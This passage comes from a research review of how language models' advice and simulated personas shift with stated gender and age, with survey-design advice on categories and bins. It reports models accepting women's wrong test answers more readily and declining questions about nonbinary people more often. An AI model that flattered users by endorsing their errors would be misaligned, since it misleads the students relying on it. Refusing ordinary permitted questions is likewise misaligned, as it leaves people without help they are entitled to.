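Some benefits have age limits, and extreme tiredness with nausea can be a sign of a heart attack in women, as Weeber and colleagues point out. A difference in answers by gender or age is justified if the attribute changes the right answer and the question doesn't already contain the information the attribute would supply.

By this test, the salary gap is hard to defend. The questions already include the user's education and experience. In one of them, the user has a job offer from a children's museum, a degree in education and three years of teaching. Three years of relevant experience is the same amount at 60 as at 25. The models may have treated older age as a sign of experience the user hadn't mentioned.

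Doctors had checked that the right answer to each medical question didn't depend on the user's demographics. If they were right, older people's greater health problems don't justify the medical gap, and the models gave more wrong answers to one age group than to the other. The questions come without correct answers, so the results can't show whether the models sent too many older people to the doctor or made the usually worse error of sending too few younger ones.

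The benefits gap is small and inconsistent. If the models had applied real age limits, the position of the age in the prompt should have made little difference, yet the gap was 3.9 points in one position and 0.2 in the other. Some questions also contain personal details that can contradict the cue, such as one in which the user claims to be under 50 even when the cue is "I am 60 years old".

There is even less reason to vary the political answers. One question is whether most gun murders in the United States involve illegally obtained guns, and the facts are the same no matter who asks.

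### Why explicit statements may overstate everyday effects

Few people state their gender when asking about blurred vision, so a model may reasonably treat such a statement as a request to use the information. Weeber and colleagues suggest that this explains why explicit statements in the user's message have a strong effect, and that tests that use them may overestimate how differently models treat people in ordinary use.

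The large age gaps in salary and medical advice disappeared when the cue was a real conversation, the most natural of the six cues. Other significant differences appeared in nine comparisons, but only two of the nine showed the same differences with any other cue. On the Reddit posts, for example, models were 0.9 points more accurate for users aged 35–54 than for those over 55 when the message stated the age, but 1.9 points less accurate when the only cue was a real conversation. Some of these differences may come from what those people happened to discuss, because there were only five conversations per group and their topics were not controlled.

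*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison with 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The study used only medical, salary and legal questions to which the user's race and gender should make no difference, so any gap counted as bias. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the gap between men and women changed direction depending on the cue, though with samples this large, some of these reversals may be tiny. In 23 per cent of cases, an audit that used a single cue would have disagreed with most cues about a gap's direction.

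Models often fail to infer who the user is from indirect cues. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race, and it was right 99 per cent of the time when the prompt stated that the user was Black. It answered "Black" in only 9 to 36 per cent of cases when given typically Black first names, depending on the list of names, and in less than 2 per cent when given earlier conversations. The researchers didn't report the same test for gender, which first names usually convey more clearly than race.

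Explicit statements of age and gender also occur in real use. People who post on the Reddit forum often add theirs, as in "(23F)", and Weeber and colleagues had to delete these notes before their test. Chatbots with a memory can also carry a fact from one conversation into the next, so a user who mentioned being 60 last month might get advice for a 60-year-old without asking for it.

### Salary advice for women and men

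Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found a gender gap in salary advice that Weeber and colleagues did not. In their paper, *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, the user was applying for a junior or senior job in one of five fields in Denver and asked what salary to request. Each model answered each prompt 30 times. Claude 3.5 Haiku's advice differed significantly between women and men in four of the ten combinations of field and level, and GPT-4o mini's did in one. Where the gaps were large, the models advised women to ask for less.

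The gaps grew when the researchers combined attributes. They put the attributes with the highest advised amounts into one persona, "male Asian expatriate", and those with the lowest into another, "female Hispanic refugee". The first was told to ask for significantly more in 35 of 40 tests. Because the personas differ in three attributes, this comparison doesn't show how much gender contributed.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. In its first experiment, 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice stated the user's gender, an age of 35 or 45, and one of three occupations. The average recommendation was $2,408 higher for men overall, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

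In the second experiment, first names and matching pronouns conveyed gender, and each of four models received 20,000 requests. All four recommended higher dollar amounts for men. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an average over models is a poor guide to any one of them. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations of the recommendations. For two groups of equal size, this means gender explains between 0.5 and 7 per cent of the variation in the advice.

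The statistical test may explain part of the disagreement with Weeber and colleagues. They pooled the answers for all jobs and models and compared the totals, so the large differences in pay between jobs counted as noise. Comparing the answers for men and women on the same job would have been more sensitive and might have shown whether the $835 gap for stated gender was real.

This doesn't explain the results for names, where Weeber and colleagues measured gaps of only $56 and $243. Pronouns may have made gender clearer in the second experiment, and the models were different. The jobs differed too. Born and colleagues asked about managers and consultants, whose pay leaves more room for negotiation than a museum coordinator's.

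The advice also differed in ways a user would find harder to notice. In the open-ended replies, 80 per cent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61 per cent of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. When the four models ranked 25 negotiable terms, the odds of a higher ranking for remote work and parental leave were about 2.3 times as great for women as for men. For stock options and help with relocation, the odds were about 1.6 times as great for men as for women.

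Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly each term suggested a breadwinner or a caregiver, to see whether this pattern followed a stereotype. The more a term suggested a caregiver, the more the models favoured it for women (a correlation of −0.71, on a scale where positive values mean a higher priority for men). The prompts contained nothing about children or family plans. Either a woman or a man might want parental leave, and the model could have responded with a question about it.

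### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and scored

Gender and age can also act together. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for applicants in 54 occupations. They gave it only a name and an occupation for each résumé, and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and the years of relevant experience. The 16 female and 16 male names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age.

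On average, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less experience. Compared with résumés written without a name, the women were younger and the men older. The gap also appeared when ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and gender itself, so the names on the list weren't the cause.

US census data show no systematic age gap between working women and men, so the gap in the model's output doesn't reflect the workforce. The model may have learned it from online material, since Guilbeault and colleagues found that women also look younger than men in more than a million images from sites such as Google and Wikipedia.

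The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, by about 0.04 points per year of age after adjusting for name and occupation. In a separate analysis, each additional year added 0.04 points more to a man's score than to a woman's. Between the ages of 30 and 60, a man's score would therefore rise by 1.2 points more than a woman's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

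These effects are small. At 0.04 points a year, the 1.6-year age gap lowers women's scores by about 0.06 points. Small differences could still matter to an employer who interviews only the top few applicants, because the predicted scores were all in the nineties.

The scores also aren't enough to conclude that ChatGPT discriminated by age, because it had written the résumés, and those of older applicants presumably described longer careers. It may also have written stronger careers for older men than for older women, which would explain the men's higher scores. A counterfactual swap, which changes only the name or date of birth on a finished résumé, would separate bias in the scoring from differences in the résumés' content.

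Tests that used real résumés found bias in a different direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews one in which seven of ten models scored men lower in at least one industry, and another that found a modest preference for women. The direction seems to depend on how the researchers frame the task and word the job description.

On age alone, *BiasLab* (2026) found that nine of ten models leaned towards older workers. It asked models whether they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and whether they agreed with the reverse. All ten rejected the claim favouring younger workers, but they supported the opposite claim much less strongly. These findings only loosely support the résumé results, because agreeing with a general statement differs from scoring an applicant.

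### Marking answers and taking tests

Two further experiments by Sorokovikova and colleagues show how much the position of a stated gender can matter. Both used 1,800 multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects, including physics, marketing and law.

In the first, the model played the role ("You are a female") and answered the questions itself. The researchers ran 720 tests across four models, comparing pairs of personas by sex, ethnicity and migrant status. Five differences were significant, and two remained so after correction for the number of personas. Chance could have produced as many as 36 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 26 per cent as a woman and 20 per cent as a man on high school mathematics, but 44 and 47 per cent on physics, so there is no sign of a general pattern.

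In the second, the user stated a gender, gave an answer and asked whether it was correct. Wherever the stated gender made a significant difference, the model was more likely to accept the woman's answer, even when it was wrong. This would harm a student who relied on the model to find her mistakes. The researchers suggest that training meant to reduce prejudice may have made the models too agreeable towards groups that often face it, but they didn't test this.

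The researchers ran 144 tests (four models, 18 subjects, and right and wrong answers) and did not correct for the number of tests. Chance alone might therefore produce about seven significant results, but these would be unlikely to all favour women, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single result. Neither experiment tested age.

### Profiles with the gender swapped

In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether gender affects how likeable a person seems. They wrote six short profiles of employees at an AI company, ranging from warm and considerate to hostile. Fourteen models rated each profile on a seven-point scale, once as written and once with the name and pronouns changed, so that Dominic became Dominique. The average rating was 4.22 for the original profiles and 4.21 for the swapped ones. When 198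 people rated the same profiles, each seeing only one of the two sets, the difference was also small and not significant.

This comparison could not have detected a general preference for one gender, so it doesn't show that gender made no difference. The original and swapped sets each had three men and three women. If a model rated every profile 4.0 as a man and 4.3 as a woman, both sets would average 4.15. The human ratings have the same problem. Comparing the male and female versions of each profile would avoid it.

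A smaller test in the same study made a direct comparison by having the models rate one more profile, of someone called Alex Wilson, with three sets of pronouns. The average rating was 5.39 with "he", 5.28 with "she" and 5.32 with "they", and these differences were not significant. This suggests that any effect of pronouns is small, at least for this profile.

Mahmud and colleagues also warn against concluding that the models are free of gender bias. The models differed most clearly from people in rating the most likeable profiles about half a point higher and the least likeable about half a point lower, a difference unrelated to gender.

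### Sizes, and what carries over to role-play

The studies measure different things, so only rough comparisons are possible:

| Task | Whose attribute | Cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary advice (Weeber and colleagues) | User | Stated age | $5,286–$7,849 more for 55+ than for 18–34 |
| Medical advice (Weeber and colleagues) | User | Stated age | 10.5–13.1 points more often advised to seek care at 55+ |
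| Salary advice (Born and colleagues) | User | Stated gender | $2,408 less for women |
| Salary advice (Born and colleagues) | Job candidate | Name and pronouns | $1,594–$15,915 less for women |
| Writing résumés (Guilbeault and colleagues) | Applicant | Name | Women 1.6 years younger |
| Scoring résumés (Guilbeault and colleagues) | Applicant | Gender and age on the résumé | Rise from age 30 to 60 is 1.2 points larger for men, out of 100 |
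| Rating likeability (Mahmud and colleagues) | Person rated | Pronouns | 0.11 points lower for "she" than "he", on a seven-point scale (not significant) |
| Knowledge test (Sorokovikova and colleagues) | Role played by the model | Stated gender | No consistent difference |

Effects tend to be larger when the prompt does less to determine the answer. A salary request has no single right answer, and a one-sentence description of a symptom gives little indication of how serious it is. A likeability profile describes the person's behaviour in detail, so gender can add less. This would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that a long profile weakens the effect of each trait, but the tasks here differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

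Only the knowledge test used a role-play prompt. Its result suggests that a female persona doesn't make a model less competent, but it is weak evidence about simulated survey respondents, because the model was asked for the correct answer, which is the same for every persona, rather than an opinion.

The other studies are at most indirect evidence. A model that assumes older users need a doctor might also make older personas sound ill, much as two of the three models made them sound lonely. None of these experiments tested that, but researchers could by asking the same questions with "I am 60 years old" and "You are 60 years old".

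## What two genders and a few age bins leave out

The experiments divided people into categories in different ways:

| Subject of the experiment | Gender categories | Age categories |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets (Magnossão de Paula and colleagues) | female, male | 18–22, 23–45, 46+ |
| Loneliness (Li and colleagues) | none | 18–34, 65+ |
| Importance of God (Czolgowski and Iyasele) | female, male | 18–29, 30–49, 50–64, 65+ |
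| Self-descriptions (Lutz and colleagues) | woman, man, nonbinary | none |
| Identity and politics, in people's own words (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson) | woman, man, nonbinary | 18–26, 27–42, 59–77 |
| Advice to users (Weeber and colleagues) | female, male, nonbinary | exact ages, later grouped as 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Salary negotiation (Born and colleagues) | woman, man | 35, 45 |

None of these studies tested a nonbinary persona with a stated age. Two left out much of middle age. One had no personas between 35 and 64, and the other had none between 43 and 58.

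### What "Sex: female" tells a model

The US National Academies' report *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits such as anatomy, chromosomes and hormones. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and gender expression is how they signal it through behaviour and appearance.

Taken literally, a prompt field such as "Sex: female" states only the persona's sex. The model has to infer her gender identity, and will usually be right because most people's gender identity matches their sex. The field gives no information about her gender expression, which varies widely among women. A model writing in her voice has to invent it, and can use stereotypes such as yoga for women and beer for men.

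Many prompts also mix the terms for sex and gender. Beck and colleagues, for example, gave the model a gender field with the value "Female". The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, criticises survey questions that ask for "gender" but offer only two answers, because it is unclear whether they measure sex or gender identity.

The human data have the same problem. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) reviewed UK surveys and found 71 questions on sex that offered only "female" and "male". Another six used pairs such as "men" and "women", and 13 had further options such as "intersex" or "non-binary". The surveys also gave transgender people different guidance on how to answer. Two surveys could therefore put the same person in different categories, and a researcher who used both as a human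 reference might not notice.

Interviewers for the European Social Survey record each participant's gender by observation rather than asking, according to Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy site that opposes the practice. Researchers used that survey as the human reference for judging male and female personas on the values questionnaire, so the reference may reflect how interviewers perceived participants' gender.

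The National Academies recommend asking what sex was on a person's original birth certificate and, in a separate question, what their current gender is, with the options "Female", "Male", "Transgender" and "I use a different term". American Indian and Alaska Native respondents also see "Two-Spirit". Comparing the two answers identifies transgender people who did not choose "Transgender". The options overlap, since a transgender woman could reasonably choose "Female" or "Transgender". Nonbinary people have to write in their own term, and the panel calls for research on adding a nonbinary option.

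British guidance is still changing. The Government Statistical Service (2024) says in a workplan last updated in October 2026 that it has just published a standard for recording sex, covering both sex at birth and sex after any change made by a legal certificate. It expects to finish qualitative research on a gender identity question in spring 2027, and will publish a standard after further checks and approval. The gender identity question in the 2021 census of England and Wales lost its accreditation because some people, especially those with limited English, seem to have misunderstood it.

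### Why nonbinary people are often missing

Even when a survey has the right question, few nonbinary people answer it. If they make up 1 per cent of a sample of 1,000, there are ten of them. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

1 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1, the average for the roughly 495 women in the same sample has a standard error of 1 ÷ √495, or about 0.04 points. The average for the ten nonbinary people could easily be off by 0.6 points in either direction, which is larger than many of the shifts researchers look for.

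Reducing the standard error to 0.10 requires 100 nonbinary people, and finding that many by random sampling would take a sample of 10,000. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited nonbinary people directly, which is much cheaper, but volunteers may differ from nonbinary people in general.

In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) used a sample of 1,060 people chosen to match the US population in sex, age and ethnicity. Fifteen participants described themselves as nonbinary, three as genderfluid and one as agender. The researchers judged these groups too small to plot beside the women and men.

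Their data also show how other studies miss such people. Twenty-five participants chose an answer other than "male" or "female", including six who preferred not to say. Prolific, which supplied the participants, listed 24 of them as male or female. Those records may be correct, because Prolific recorded sex and the researchers asked about gender identity. But a study that relied on Prolific's records would have counted those 24 people as men or women.

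Wrong answers distort the results more for a small group. Suppose five of the other 990 people tick "nonbinary" by accident or as a joke. The group now has 15 members, and a third of them don't belong in it. The Government Statistical Service warns that people with variations in sex characteristics are so few that wrong answers could outnumber right ones.

Data on people's gender identity are also becoming scarcer in the United States. The Williams Institute's *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (2026) counts 360 federal data collections that dropped at least one question on these subjects between January 2025 and January 2026. Most of the deleted questions were about gender identity.

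Models may also leave gaps in the data by declining to answer questions about nonbinary people. For *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, researchers asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a nonbinary person had a given physical feature. People agreed with one another most about women and least about nonbinary people. The 16 models given the same questions declined to answer more often when the person was nonbinary. Comparing human and model answers about nonbinary people can therefore mean comparing a noisy human average with a model average that covers only some of the questions.

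### Why a unisex name is not a nonbinary identity

Some researchers convey gender through first names, which makes nonbinary personas hard to represent. Weeber and colleagues took names from North Carolina voter records and treated a name as female, for example, if 90 per cent of the people who had it were women. No name identifies nonbinary people in this way, so the researchers gave the nonbinary persona names that men and women share and relabelled it "unisex" in their results.

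Suppose that 49 per cent of people called Casey are women, 49 per cent are men and 2 per cent are nonbinary. A model that interprets the name correctly will assign a probability of about 49 per cent to Casey being a woman and the same to Casey being a man, so its average answer should fall about halfway between its answers for women and men. Nonbinary people's real answers could be higher or lower than those of both women and men, which no mixture of women's and men's answers would reproduce. Many nonbinary people also have names that are typical of one sex.

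### Gender as a seven-point scale

Fadaei and colleagues used a scale instead of fixed gender categories. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 a number from 0 (very masculine language) to 6 (very feminine language) and told them to let it shape their tone and wording. The prompt set gender expression without specifying a gender identity, and it included an instruction not to reveal a gender.

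Each participant had five three-minute chats with one of the models, knowing that it was an AI. Some chats had a set topic (commuting, relationships or sport). After each chat, participants rated their partner on the same seven-point scale:

| Style in the prompt | Number in the prompt | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Very masculine | 0 | 1.76 |
| Moderately masculine | 1 | 1.98 |
| Slightly masculine | 2 | 2.27 |
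| Neither | 3 | 2.73 |
| Slightly feminine | 4 | 3.52 |
| Moderately feminine | 5 | 3.88 |
| Very feminine | 6 | 4.27 |

The average rating rises at every step, but by unequal amounts. Going from "neither" to "slightly feminine" raised it by 0.79, while going from "very" to "moderately" masculine raised it by 0.22. The averages range from 1.76 to 4.27, about 40 per cent of the scale. A prompt that offers only "man" and "woman" gives two points somewhere on such a curve, which is not enough to show its shape.

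The models may have expressed gender more strongly than the narrow range suggests. For "very feminine" chats, the average rating was 4.27 but the median was 5, so at least half the ratings were near the feminine end and a minority of low ones pulled the average down. One participant rated a "very feminine" partner as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts. With the more masculine prompts, participants also perceived chats about sport as more masculine than chats about relationships.

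Ratings also depend on the reader. Women rated the middle styles as slightly more masculine than men did, though the difference for "neither" was barely significant (p = 0.047).

The scale treats masculinity and femininity as opposites, so someone who is strongly both and someone who is neither would both score 3. Two separate scales would distinguish them. The study also measured how the models sounded, so it doesn't show whether a more feminine style would change a simulated respondent's answers to a survey. To test that, researchers would need human respondents who had rated their own expression on the same scale.

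A prompt that doesn't specify an age can evidently still suggest one. Several participants perceived an age as well as a gender. One thought that a "moderately feminine" partner sounded "like a teen girl", and a nonbinary participant compared a "neither" partner to a soccer mom.

### How age bins hide a curve

Suppose that people's average ratings of a product depend on age as follows:

| Age | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
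|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The three younger ages average 3.93, and so do the three older ones. A researcher who compares people under 45 with people over 45 would conclude that age makes no difference, although 50-year-olds rate the product 0.6 points higher than 70-year-olds. A model that ignored age completely would match this result. With three bins, the averages are 3.8, 4.2 and 3.8, which shows that ratings peak in the middle group.

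The shoppers in the personal care surveys had such a peak in middle age. Comparing only the youngest and oldest groups, as the loneliness experiment did, would also miss it.

Even with exact ages, the analysis has to allow for a curve, for example by including the square of age in a regression. The correlation between age and rating in the table is zero because correlation measures only straight-line trends.

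When the trend really is straight, bins do a different kind of damage. Suppose that ages follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the median, coding the younger half as −1 and the older half as +1. The correlation between this code and the original ages equals the average distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. For a bell curve, that is √(2 ÷ π), or about 0.80. The correlation with the ratings shrinks by the same factor:

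correlation after the split ≈ 0.80 × correlation with exact age

A correlation of 0.20 becomes 0.16, and the share of variation explained falls from 4 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. The researcher would need about 57 per cent more people to detect the effect equally well. Real adult ages are spread more evenly than a bell curve, and for a perfectly even spread the correlation is multiplied by 0.87.

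Adding more age bins quickly recovers most of the correlation lost by grouping ages. If ages follow a bell curve, three groups of equal size keep about 89% of it and four keep 93%. Four bins are therefore enough to capture a steady trend, provided that each covers a reasonable range of ages.

### What age is "46+"?

The age bins for the sexist tweets had unreasonable ranges. The youngest bin spanned five years and the middle one spanned 23, so a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old shared a persona. The oldest bin had no upper limit.

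The average age in an open-ended bin depends on who took part. Annotators over 45 from a website for paid research might mostly be around 50, whereas the same bin in a national survey would average in the sixties. The label "46+" doesn't specify which of these groups a model should imitate.

None of the experiments tested what age a model adopts when given such a label. It might answer as a 46-year-old, as someone in late middle age, or as an old person because the label refers to the oldest group. In the invented ratings above, people of 50, 60 and 70 average 3.93. A model answering accurately as a 50-year-old would give 4.2, and one answering accurately as a 70-year-old would give 3.6, so both would miss the group's average.

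To find out which age shaped a model's ratings for "46+", a researcher could run the same questions with exact ages of 46, 55, 65, 75 and 85 and see which answers come closest. This would be a better test than asking the model how old its persona is, which is easy but may not give the age that shaped the ratings. Weeber and colleagues avoided the problem by putting a single age in each prompt and grouping the ages afterwards. This is safer because a researcher can regroup exact ages later but can't recover them from a bin.

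### Age and generation

A stated age can also mean a stage of life or a generation. A person who was 65 in 1990 was born in 1925, and one who was 65 in 2022 was born in 1957. They may share worries about retirement but have quite different views on marriage.

A model's training text covers people who were the same age in different decades, so if a prompt says "aged 65" without a date, the model's answers may mix people from different generations. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by including the date of the human survey in the prompt. Labels such as "Baby Boomer" specify the generation more clearly, but they bring their own stereotypes because people often use them to complain about a generation.

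A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, since everyone of the same age in it was born at about the same time. Surveys that repeat a question over decades include 65-year-olds from several generations. Researchers could test whether a model distinguishes age from generation by giving it the prompts "aged 65 in 1990" and "aged 65 in 2022" and comparing its answers with the surveys from those years.

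### Finer categories need more people

Researchers have good reason to use broad categories, because narrower ones can leave too few human respondents for comparison. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three models how important God is in their lives, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with the World Values Survey. Combining three countries, two sexes, four age groups and three levels of education gave 72 possible personas. The researchers dropped nine of these, seven of them American, because each had fewer than ten human respondents.

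The researchers measured the distance between the model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups of about ten people, the 95 per cent confidence interval was about 0.30 wide, compared with less than 0.05 for groups of over 300. They had considered adding social class, which would have made 360 combinations, but many of those had fewer than five respondents.

Small groups also produce extreme results by chance. When Czolgowski and Iyasele looked for the personas that each model matched worst, they ranked them by the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a group of ten with one extremely bad score would not top the list.

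For age, a researcher could avoid much of this trade-off by fitting one smooth curve for women and one for men. The survey has roughly 2,500 American respondents. Dividing them by sex and single year of age from 18 to 87 would leave about 18 people in each of 140 groups, with a standard error of 0.24 standard deviations. Four equal age bins for each sex would have about 310 people each and a standard error of 0.06. A curve with a single bend has only three numbers to estimate, so its typical standard error would be about 0.05, and the researcher would not have to choose where each age bin begins. A smooth curve can still miss an abrupt change, such as one at retirement.

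### Testing gender and age together

Most of the experiments varied gender and age separately. That can hide an effect completely, as these invented ratings show:

| | Aged 25 | Aged 65 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Men | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Neither gender nor age seems to matter on average, but women and men differ by 0.6 points at both ages, in opposite directions. When ChatGPT scored résumés, the pattern was similar but weaker. Young women scored above young men, but older men scored highest.

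Combinations of gender and age are easy to add to model prompts but expensive to study in people. With two genders, two ages and equal numbers of people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the overall gap between women and men is 2 ÷ √N standard deviations, where N is the total number of people. The standard error of the change in that gap between the two ages is 4 ÷ √N, so measuring the change as precisely as the gap takes four times as many people. Weeber and colleagues tested one attribute at a time for a different reason, which was that combinations would have required an unmanageable number of model runs.

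### Repeated answers are not extra people

Running a model more often on one prompt gives a more precise estimate of that model's probabilities for that prompt. It adds no information about women or 65-year-olds, so it can't make up for scarce human data.

They can also make trivial differences look important. Suppose that a female and a male persona differ by 0.02 points on a scale where the answers have a standard deviation of 1. With 50,000 answers for each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ 50,000), or about 0.006, so the difference is highly statistically significant. It is still tiny, and another wording of the prompt might reverse it. In the loneliness experiment, a change of wording reversed GPT-5.6 Terra's age gap for France, and collecting more answers would not have settled which direction was right.

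Even with people, repeated answers count for less than new participants. Fadaei and colleagues had five ratings from each participant and allowed for this when they planned their sample, using a cautious assumption that one person's ratings would have a correlation of 0.20. The usual formula is:

effective number = number of answers ÷ (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation)

Dividing the 5,300 ratings by 1.8 gives the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ratings. If each person gave the same answer every time, the correlation between their answers would be 1, and the effective number of ratings would equal the number of people.

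Czolgowski and Iyasele drew 100 answers per persona and calculated the uncertainty from the human respondents alone, reasoning that the model's answers are not a sample from a larger population. They are right that the answers are not a sample of people, but 100 answers give only an estimate of the model's own probabilities. If a model has a 50% chance of choosing an option, the observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

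Large collections of ready-made personas have the same limitation. In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) examined a million fictional Koreans published by NVIDIA. They describe the million as a number of rows, not a sample size. They compared the mix of sex, age and province with official figures for April 2026. The share of any subgroup defined by these three details could be off by up to 1.81 percentage points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. The match is good, but it covers only the mix of personas, not the answers a model would give for them.

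### A design that avoids these problems

Suppose researchers want to know how gender and age affect a model's ratings of 40 online comments. They could combine three genders (woman, man and nonbinary person) with seven exact ages from 20 to 80 to make 21 personas. Each prompt would also give the year of the human survey. With five wordings, they would need 4,200 prompts (21 × 5 × 40). If the model's probabilities are available, each prompt needs to run only once.

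House numbers could serve as a placebo for ages. A prompt such as "You are a person who lives at number 65" gives the model a role and contains the same number as "aged 65", but the house number should not affect the rating. Seven house numbers from 20 to 80 would add 1,400 prompts, and a baseline with no persona would add 200. If ratings change as much between house numbers 20 and 80 as between ages 20 and 80, the age effect is not worth interpreting.

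The human reference would take most of the budget. The researchers might recruit 400 women, 400 men and 100 nonbinary people, with ages spread evenly, and have everyone rate all 40 comments. Participants would give their year of birth and answer the two questions that the National Academies recommend, with "nonbinary" as an added option. If people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the gap between women and men would be 0.07. That is small enough to detect a real gap of 0.2 reliably. The nonbinary sample would be large enough for a usable overall average but too small for a detailed curve by age.

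The researchers would fit curves of rating by age to the human and simulated data, separately for each gender, and compare them. They would calculate the model's gender gap for each wording and estimate its uncertainty by resampling comments and wordings, because treating repeated answers as independent would make the estimate look too certain. If the gap changed direction between wordings, they could not draw a conclusion about its direction. They would also compare two random halves of the human participants to see how close a match to expect.

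Researchers who can't afford to recruit 900 participants can use an existing survey if they adapt the prompt to it. If the survey recorded sex with two options and age in bins, the personas should use the same two options. Each persona should also have an exact age, drawn from the people in its bin, if the original records include exact ages. The results would then apply to women and men as that survey counted them, and nonbinary people would remain untested.
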